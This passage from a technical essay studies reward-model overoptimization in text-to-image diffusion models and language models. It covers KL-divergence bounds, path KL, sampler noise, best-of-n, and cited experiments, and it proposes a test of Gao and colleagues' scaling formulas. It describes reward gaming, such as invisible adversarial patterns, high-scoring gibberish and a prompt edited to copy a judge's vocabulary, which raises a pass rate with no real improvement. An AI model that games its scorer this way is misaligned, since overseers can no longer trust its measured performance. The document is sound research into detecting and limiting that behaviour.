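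The part of the law that depends on K has a short proof. Let p be the original generator's distribution, q the optimized one's, and r the reward, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under p. For any t > 0, define a third distribution that gives each output a probability proportional to p · exp(t(r − μ)). The KL divergence of q from this distribution can't be negative, and writing it out gives

t · (average of r under q − μ) ≤ K + log E[ exp(t(r − μ)) ]

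where E is the average under p. If r is normally distributed under p, the last term is exactly t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For normally distributed scores, best-of-n comes close to this limit. The best of 16 samples gains 1.77σ on average, compared with a limit of 1.92σ at the same KL divergence. The best of 60,000 gains about 4.3σ, compared with a limit of about 4.5σ.

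The proof does not depend on what the outputs are, so it holds for images as well as text. Aouad and colleagues apply it to the gold reward, but it holds equally for the proxy. Mroueh shows that the scores need not be exactly normal, as long as their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. In that case, σ is the width of that distribution. For a diffusion model, the path KL can replace K because it is never smaller than K, though this may make the limit looser.

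If an image generator and a language model start with proxy scores that have the same spread and Gaussian-like tails, the same KL divergence allows the same maximum proxy gain for both. This limit depends on how often the original model already produces high-scoring outputs, so the millions of bits available for barely visible changes in an image do not raise it.

Suppose a faint pattern raises the score enormously but appears in only one in a billion of the original generator's samples. A generator that always produces the pattern has moved at least log(10⁹), or about 21 nats, from the original, even if the change to each picture is invisible. With Gaussian-like tails, the score can rise by at most about 6.5σ at 21 nats. A pattern that raises it by 20σ would violate that assumption, so the proof would not apply. Mroueh confirms that heavier tails allow larger gains.

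Adversarial patterns could well give image rewards such a tail, but text rewards may have one too, since gibberish that language models almost never write can score far above good answers. Scoring a few thousand ordinary outputs can't show whether a reward has such a tail, because outputs this rare would not appear among them.

Any score with fixed limits satisfies the condition, with σ at most half its range. CLIP's score lies between −1 and 1, so the bound holds with σ = 1. That isn't much help, because a correct edit in Ganz and Elad's test raised the score by only 0.029.

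The same argument applied to the negative of the gold reward limits how far the gold reward can fall, again to σ√(2K) if its lower tail is Gaussian-like. The argument also implies that Gao and colleagues' formulas can't hold everywhere. Their reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and σ = 1, the curve exceeds σ√(2K) when K is below about 0.13 nats. They tried formulas with a finite initial slope, but the simplest one extrapolated much worse.

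### Optimizing weights, selection and prompts

A limit on the gain does not determine which outputs an optimizer will favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to raise a score: training the generator's weights, selecting among its outputs, and editing the instructions it receives with every request. In one case Wahi reports, an edited prompt raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

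Wahi then uses a toy example with five possible outputs and simple stand-ins for the three methods. The stand-in for training reweights the outputs freely according to their scores. The one for prompt editing can reweight them only by a limited amount along one fixed direction. Selection is ordinary best-of-n, up to n = 4,096. The average gold reward starts at 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table gives the gold reward, and the first two figures in its last column follow from the probabilities and scores that Wahi specifies.

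| Method | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Training weights | rises to 0.67, ends at 0.40 | ends at 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | rises to 0.68, ends at 0.10 | ends at 0.00 |
| Editing prompts | ends at 0.60 | ends at 0.04 |

With the first proxy, the restricted method does best because it can't concentrate on the worst output. With the second, it does almost as badly as best-of-n because it can already reach the outputs where the proxy is wrong. The gold reward also falls from the start under training and best-of-n, without the early improvement in Gao and colleagues' curves. The shape of the curve therefore depends on where the proxy's errors lie as well as on the optimizer. The endpoints depend on how far Wahi pushed each method, so the example can't be used to rank the methods. It also involved no language model.

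Another of Wahi's examples shows why KL divergence alone can't predict the damage. A generator has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the proxy scores the second 1 and the others 0. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.28 nats and lowers the average proxy score from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing the original probabilities instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the average score to 0.40.

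## Whether those curves hold for diffusion models

Testing the two formulas on an image generator requires measuring the gold reward at several known KL divergences. Best-of-n sampling makes this straightforward because its KL divergence depends only on n, provided the model hardly ever produces the same output twice. Diffusion models meet that condition, so Gao and colleagues' horizontal axis also works for images. When a diffusion model is instead trained on the reward, experimenters cannot compute the KL divergence over finished images and need a substitute.

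Reward backpropagation is a further problem because Gao and colleagues studied only best-of-n and PPO. Their data don't show which curve, if either, a generator follows when it learns from exact derivatives. There is some evidence that the reinforcement learning formula still holds when the optimizer changes, though only on text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a language model on preference comparisons without a reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but the quadratic was a weak baseline. It starts out proportional to d², while the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose much faster at the start.

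### Path KL

*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can calculate the probability of a finished picture, because that would require integrating over every sequence of noisy arrays that could end in it.

Path KL therefore compares whole sequences, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. As *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) notes, the chain rule for KL divergence splits this comparison into one term per step. The starting noise has the same distribution for both generators, so it adds nothing. At step t, the trained generator's bell curve has its centre at μθ and the original's at μ₀, and both have the same standard deviation σₜ. The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σₜ². Summing over the steps gives

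path KL = Σₜ E[ ‖μθ(xₜ, c) − μ₀(xₜ, c)‖² / (2σₜ²) ]

where c is the prompt and E averages over the arrays xₜ that the trained generator passes through. *Implicit Diffusion* (2024) gives the continuous-time version, an integral instead of a sum, and points out that one can estimate it while generating the picture.

The path KL grows quickly. Suppose a generator takes 50 steps in a latent of 16,384 numbers, and training shifts the mean of each number by 1% of that step's noise standard deviation. Each step then adds 0.82 nats, for a total of 41. In the worked examples for language models, the gold reward peaked at about 6 nats for best-of-n and 20 for reinforcement learning.

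Path KL can exceed the divergence between finished pictures because it also counts changes that later steps undo. If training pushes the array one way at one step and back at the next, the pictures stay the same but the path KL rises. The two can also be equal. Deng and colleagues show that the ideal result of training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each sequence by a factor that depends only on the reward of its final picture. Sequences that end in the same picture then keep their relative probabilities, so the two divergences are equal. Real training only approximates this ideal, and cannot reach it if the starting noise largely determines the picture, so the size of the gap in actual runs is unknown.

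### What happens when the sampler is deterministic

Every term of the path KL has σₜ² in the denominator. When a sampler adds no fresh noise, σₜ is zero and each step has only one possible result. If the trained generator's result differs at all from the original's, the path KL is infinite. The divergence between the two generators' distributions of finished images can still be small, because the random starting noise spreads the images out.

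This matters because developers often train with a random sampler and then generate pictures with a faster, deterministic one. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of samplers with an adjustable noise level η, ranging from deterministic at η = 0 to the standard random sampler at η = 1. Before reward training, if the network is accurate, every η gives the same distribution of pictures.

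Their equations also show how path KL depends on η. In a short interval of time, a given change in the network's output moves the centre in proportion to 1 + η², while the variance of the noise is proportional to η². If the change in the network's output is the same at every η, the path KL is proportional to

(1 + η²)² / η²

This distance is smallest at η = 1. It is 3% larger at η = 1.2, about 25 times larger at η = 0.1, and infinite at η = 0. Two laboratories that make the same change to the same generator could therefore report very different distances if they use different samplers.

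The pictures themselves change far less. Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with DDPO at three noise levels, then generated pictures from the same weights with and without randomness. They used PickScore as a held-out score.

| η in training | ImageReward, deterministic | ImageReward, random | PickScore, deterministic | PickScore, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.320 | – | 20.69 | – |
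| 1.0 | 0.837 | 0.918 | 20.89 | 20.94 |
| 1.2 | 0.915 | 1.031 | 20.95 | 20.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.771 | 0.907 | 20.90 | 20.95 |

Deterministic sampling lowered the optimized score by 9% to 15%, although it made the path KL between the generator and its starting point infinite. PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score rose in every run, so these runs probably stopped before any overoptimization.

*Scores as Actions* (2024) gives a finite bound on the divergence between finished pictures for deterministic samplers. The bound is an integral of the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, including how that difference varies between neighbouring arrays. The training method drops the part about neighbouring arrays to save computation, which removes the guarantee. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses a KL penalty that adds up squared differences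 between noise predictions without dividing by the step variances, so the result isn't in nats. Distances from different papers on diffusion models are therefore rarely comparable with one another, let alone with those for language models.

### An illustrative example

A simple model, not based on any experiment, shows how the number of directions in a picture could affect the curves. Treat a picture as a list x of n numbers that the original generator draws independently from a standard normal distribution. The proxy reward is a·x, a sum of these numbers with weights a. The gold reward is

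b·x − (c/2)|x|²

where b holds the weights that match human judgement. The second term is a penalty that grows as the picture becomes more unusual in any direction.

Now optimize by multiplying the probability of each picture by exp(t · a·x), the same kind of reweighting as in Deng and colleagues' ideal solution. The result is again a normal distribution with the same spread, but its centre has moved from 0 to t·a. The KL divergence is t²|a|²/2, so the distance d is t|a|/√2. In terms of d, the centre has moved by √2·d in the direction of a, and the average gold reward has changed by

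√2 · (a·b / |a|) · d − c · d²

This is the best-of-n formula with α = √2 · (a·b)/|a| and β = c. The proxy reward rises by √2 · |a| · d, which equals the general limit σ√(2K) because the proxy reward's standard deviation σ is |a|.

Suppose b has length 1 and a differs from b by 0.01 in each of the n directions, with random signs. Together the errors have length 0.01√n and are nearly at right angles to b, so the cosine of the angle between a and b is about 1/√(1 + 0.0001n), and α is √2 times this cosine. The table uses c = 0.2, with n set first to the size of Stable Diffusion's latent and then to that of a 512 × 512 image.

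| Number of directions | Cosine | α | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with a perfect proxy | 1 | 1.41 | 12.5 | 2.50 |
| 16,384 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 4.7 | 0.95 |
| 786,432 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The errors are equally small in both imperfect cases, but almost no gain is possible in the one with 48 times as many directions. This is one way the first premise, that an image allows more small changes, could make learned rewards for images easier to exploit even at the same KL divergence.

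The result depends heavily on the assumption that the error per direction stays the same as n grows. If the errors shrank as 1/√n, as the weights of a newly initialized network do, their combined length would not change with n, and neither would α. Most image reward models also score a picture using features from a pretrained network, so the number of independent errors may be closer to the number of features than to the number of pixels. A text reward model with as many independent errors as an image reward model would do just as badly.

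The example doesn't reproduce all the language model results either. In the example, a better proxy raises only α, but in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments both constants changed with the size of the reward model. Reweighting is also the ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, yet it produces the best-of-n formula instead of the reinforcement learning formula, which contains a logarithm.

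### Faint changes cost more KL than visible ones

Even a correct KL divergence does not measure how visible a change is. Suppose that each colour value in the fine grain of a picture varies independently, following a bell curve, when everything else in the picture stays fixed. Call the standard deviation of that curve the local standard deviation. In some pictures it may be only a level or two out of 256, so nobody would notice if every value shifted by that amount in a fixed pattern of ups and downs.

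Shifting a bell curve by one standard deviation produces a KL divergence of half a nat. A 512 × 512 image has 786,432 colour values, so shifting each by one local standard deviation produces about 393,000 nats. If each of these shifts changes the proxy reward by the same amount, up or down, then shifting every value in the direction that raises the proxy increases it by 887σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score due to grain alone. With a limit of 10 nats, each value could shift by only about 0.005 local standard deviations, and the gain would be at most 4.5σ.

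A conspicuous change can require much less KL divergence. Suppose the original generator writes a number into one in a million of its pictures for a prompt that asks for eight turtles. If a new generator always writes a number, and its pictures are otherwise distributed like the original's numbered ones, its KL divergence from the original is only 13.8 nats.

A KL limit of 20 nats would therefore rule out the faint pattern and permit the lettering, while a limit on visible change would do the opposite. This could help explain why generators trained with a KL penalty still show visible faults. It also means most of the extra room in an image lies at KL distances that the language-model curves don't cover, because picking the best of 60,000 answers moves only 10 nats from the original generator.

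The estimate is too simple because it treats the grain in each value as independent of the others. In Stable Diffusion, the only possible patterns are those the fixed decoder can produce from some latent. But shifting each of the latent's 16,384 numbers by one local standard deviation would still add about 8,000 nats of KL divergence. The protection also exists only if the developer limits the KL divergence, and many runs with reward backpropagation have no such limit.

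### Best-of-n sampling on pictures

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, came closest to producing a best-of-n curve for a diffusion model. They drew 16, 64 or 256 pictures per prompt from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and selected the best according to each of several reward models. By the usual formula, these sample sizes correspond to KL divergences of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats.

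With BLIP-2, a vision-language model not trained on human preferences, the selected pictures got worse as n increased. Some pictures selected with CLIP were arguably less realistic at larger n, and some selected with ImageReward showed objects only partly in view. BLIP-2 was also one of the weakest judges. In a separate test with human labels, it scored a good picture above a bad one 56.5% of the time for prompts about the number of objects, compared with 73.1% for PickScore. This order is what one would expect from the best-of-n formula, where a weak proxy would have a small α and therefore an early peak.

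But this evidence about larger n comes from example pictures. Kim and colleagues used human ratings of the selected pictures to compare reward models at the same n, not to plot quality against n. The raters also saw the top four pictures for each prompt, which is slightly weaker selection than taking the single best, as the formula assumes. The study suggests that pictures can get worse within 5 nats when the proxy is poor, but it doesn't provide the data to fit a curve.

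Kim and colleagues also found that the same reward can have different effects under different optimizers. Their own reward lowers a picture's score if the picture fits similar but wrong prompts nearly as well as the right one. Supervised training on the top-scoring pictures won about twice as many comparisons as it lost on how well pictures matched the prompt, with similar image quality. Policy gradient improved the match even more but made the pictures look worse. They suspect that the stronger optimizer improved the match at the expense of quality because the people who labeled the data for tuning the reward had mainly judged the match.

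### Proxy and held-out scores during training

For trained generators, plotting a held-out score against the optimized one can avoid the problem of measuring KL. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They trained it separately on the aesthetics predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore, and each time tracked a different reward model as the held-out score. They count a slow rise in the held-out score, as well as a fall, as a sign of overoptimization.

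The curves depended on the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 2 and with 100 weight updates for each batch of sampled pictures. Making 100 updates raised the optimized score with fewer pictures but worsened the overoptimization. Their own method also made 100 updates per batch, but it estimated a separate reward for each denoising step, and its held-out scores were better than those of DDPO and AlignProp. Kang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off within one method when they varied a discount factor that sets how much weight the early denoising steps get. Higher values raised the aesthetic score faster but made the pictures less varied and less faithful to their prompts.

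This differs from the results for language models, where Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold reward for best-of-n and PPO, even though the two methods were far apart in KL. If the relationship depends on the optimizer's settings for diffusion models, one pair of constants per reward model won't be enough. The comparison isn't exact, since the held-out scores in the diffusion experiments come from other reward models, which were trained on different data and partly for different purposes. Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled the proxy's training data, so it measured exactly what the proxy was supposed to learn.

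*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* plots reward against KL for generators trained with DRaFT. Each point is a separate 32-GPU-hour training run with a different penalty strength. A strength of 10 gave good pictures with SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value when trained on PickScore and did best at 0.1. Gao and colleagues' two language models, by contrast, peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Still, a stronger penalty should keep a generator closer to the original, so Stable Diffusion 1.4's breakdown looks more like unstable training than overoptimization. The vertical axis is also a reward model's score, so the plot can't show where human judgement would peak.

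The most complete figures come from *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025). They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, using either the accuracy of the lettering in a picture or GenEval's object checks as the proxy. Their method, also called GARDO, applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose proxy scores are most suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. It also periodically replaces the reference generator with the current one, and gives more weight to good pictures that differ from the others. The table shows two held-out scores, PickScore and HPSv3 (a newer Human Preference Score).

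| Proxy and method | Steps | Proxy score | HPSv3 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering, untrained | – | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 |
| Lettering, no penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 |
| Lettering, ordinary KL penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 |
| Lettering, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 |
| Lettering, GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 22.31 |
| GenEval, untrained | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 |
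| GenEval, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 |
| GenEval, ordinary KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 |

Without a penalty, both proxies rose sharply while the held-out scores fell below those of the untrained generator. Both the runs with no penalty and those with the ordinary penalty skip a GRPO step that divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. When all pictures in a group score nearly the same, this division magnifies tiny, often meaningless differences. Including the division without a penalty lowered HPSv3 further, to 8.11 for lettering and 6.73 for GenEval.

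The ordinary penalty kept the held-out scores up but gave lower proxy scores, so it may have worked like early stopping, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Stopping a run without a penalty when its lettering score reaches 0.86, then comparing the held-out scores, would test this. Early stopping alone can't explain GARDO's result, because GARDO reached the same lettering score as the run without a penalty, with an HPSv3 score 1.4 points higher. GARDO also used two additional reward models to help decide which pictures to penalize. Additional reward models can improve the relationship between proxy and gold reward without contradicting a curve fitted to a single proxy.

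The lettering runs with GARDO include the only series with scores from more than one stage of training. PickScore went from 22.40 to 22.41 and then 22.31, and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 9.75 and then 9.51, while the proxy kept rising. Both formulas predict this rise and fall, but the changes are small and the table doesn't include KL divergences. Each formula also has two constants, so either would fit two trained stages almost perfectly.

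Both proxies measure only one aspect of a picture, so the drop in the held-out scores may come from an incomplete reward rather than from small adversarial changes.

Moving away from the original generator can also improve results. He et al. trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. Its accuracy rose from 1% before training to 9% with a strong KL penalty, 27% with a weaker one, 28% with none and 38% with GARDO. A correct count is close to a true gold reward, and the strong penalty prevented most of the improvement.

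### An experiment that would test the formulas

Nobody appears to have published a fit of either formula to a diffusion model. Researchers could test this with existing methods by copying Gao and colleagues' design. A large image reward model would serve as the gold standard and label about 100,000 pairs of pictures from the original generator, and proxy models of several sizes would learn from those labels. The gold model should start from a different pretrained network than the proxies. If all were built on CLIP, a pattern that fools the proxy might also fool the gold model, and the gold reward would appear to keep rising. People should also compare the pictures at a few stages.

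Best-of-n should come first because its distances are exact. At 2 seconds per picture, generating 1,000 pictures for a prompt takes about 33 minutes and reaches 5.9 nats, and the same pictures can be reused to estimate results for every smaller n. Generating 60,000 would take about 33 hours per prompt, so it would be practical only for a small set of prompts.

The same generator would then be trained against each proxy with policy gradient and with reward backpropagation, using several random seeds and no KL penalty. All runs should use the same sampler at η = 1 in both training and evaluation, because path KL is finite at that setting and smallest for a given change in the network.

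Path KL gives only an upper limit, but the inequality behind the bound σ√(2K) also gives a lower one. For any function h that assigns a number to a picture,

K ≥ E[h under the trained generator] − log E[exp(h) under the original generator]

One can train a network h on pictures from both generators to maximize the right-hand side. With a million pictures, one can't reliably measure more than about 14 nats this way, so the estimate would be useful mainly early in a run. If the two limits were far apart, each point's horizontal position would be a range, and the fit would have to allow for that.

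The constants should be fitted only to the early part of each curve, for example up to n = 1,000 for best-of-n, and the formula would then have to predict the rest. Runs in which the proxy reward collapses should be left out of the fit, because a formula for overoptimization isn't meant to describe them. Deng and colleagues, for example, found that their training soon produced meaningless noise if they didn't limit the size of each update.

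It would count against the formulas if their predictions missed the later gold rewards by much more than the differences between random seeds, and always in the same direction, or if β did not shrink as the reward model grew. If reward backpropagation and policy gradient gave different gold rewards at the same proxy reward, each optimizer would need its own constants, and a curve measured with one would be a poor guide to when to stop the other. If they differed only in the number of steps needed to reach a given proxy reward, using the reward model's derivatives would only make optimization faster.

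The gold reward might also rise and then level off while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Neither formula has a plateau, but a generator would produce one if it had learned to add patterns nobody can see.
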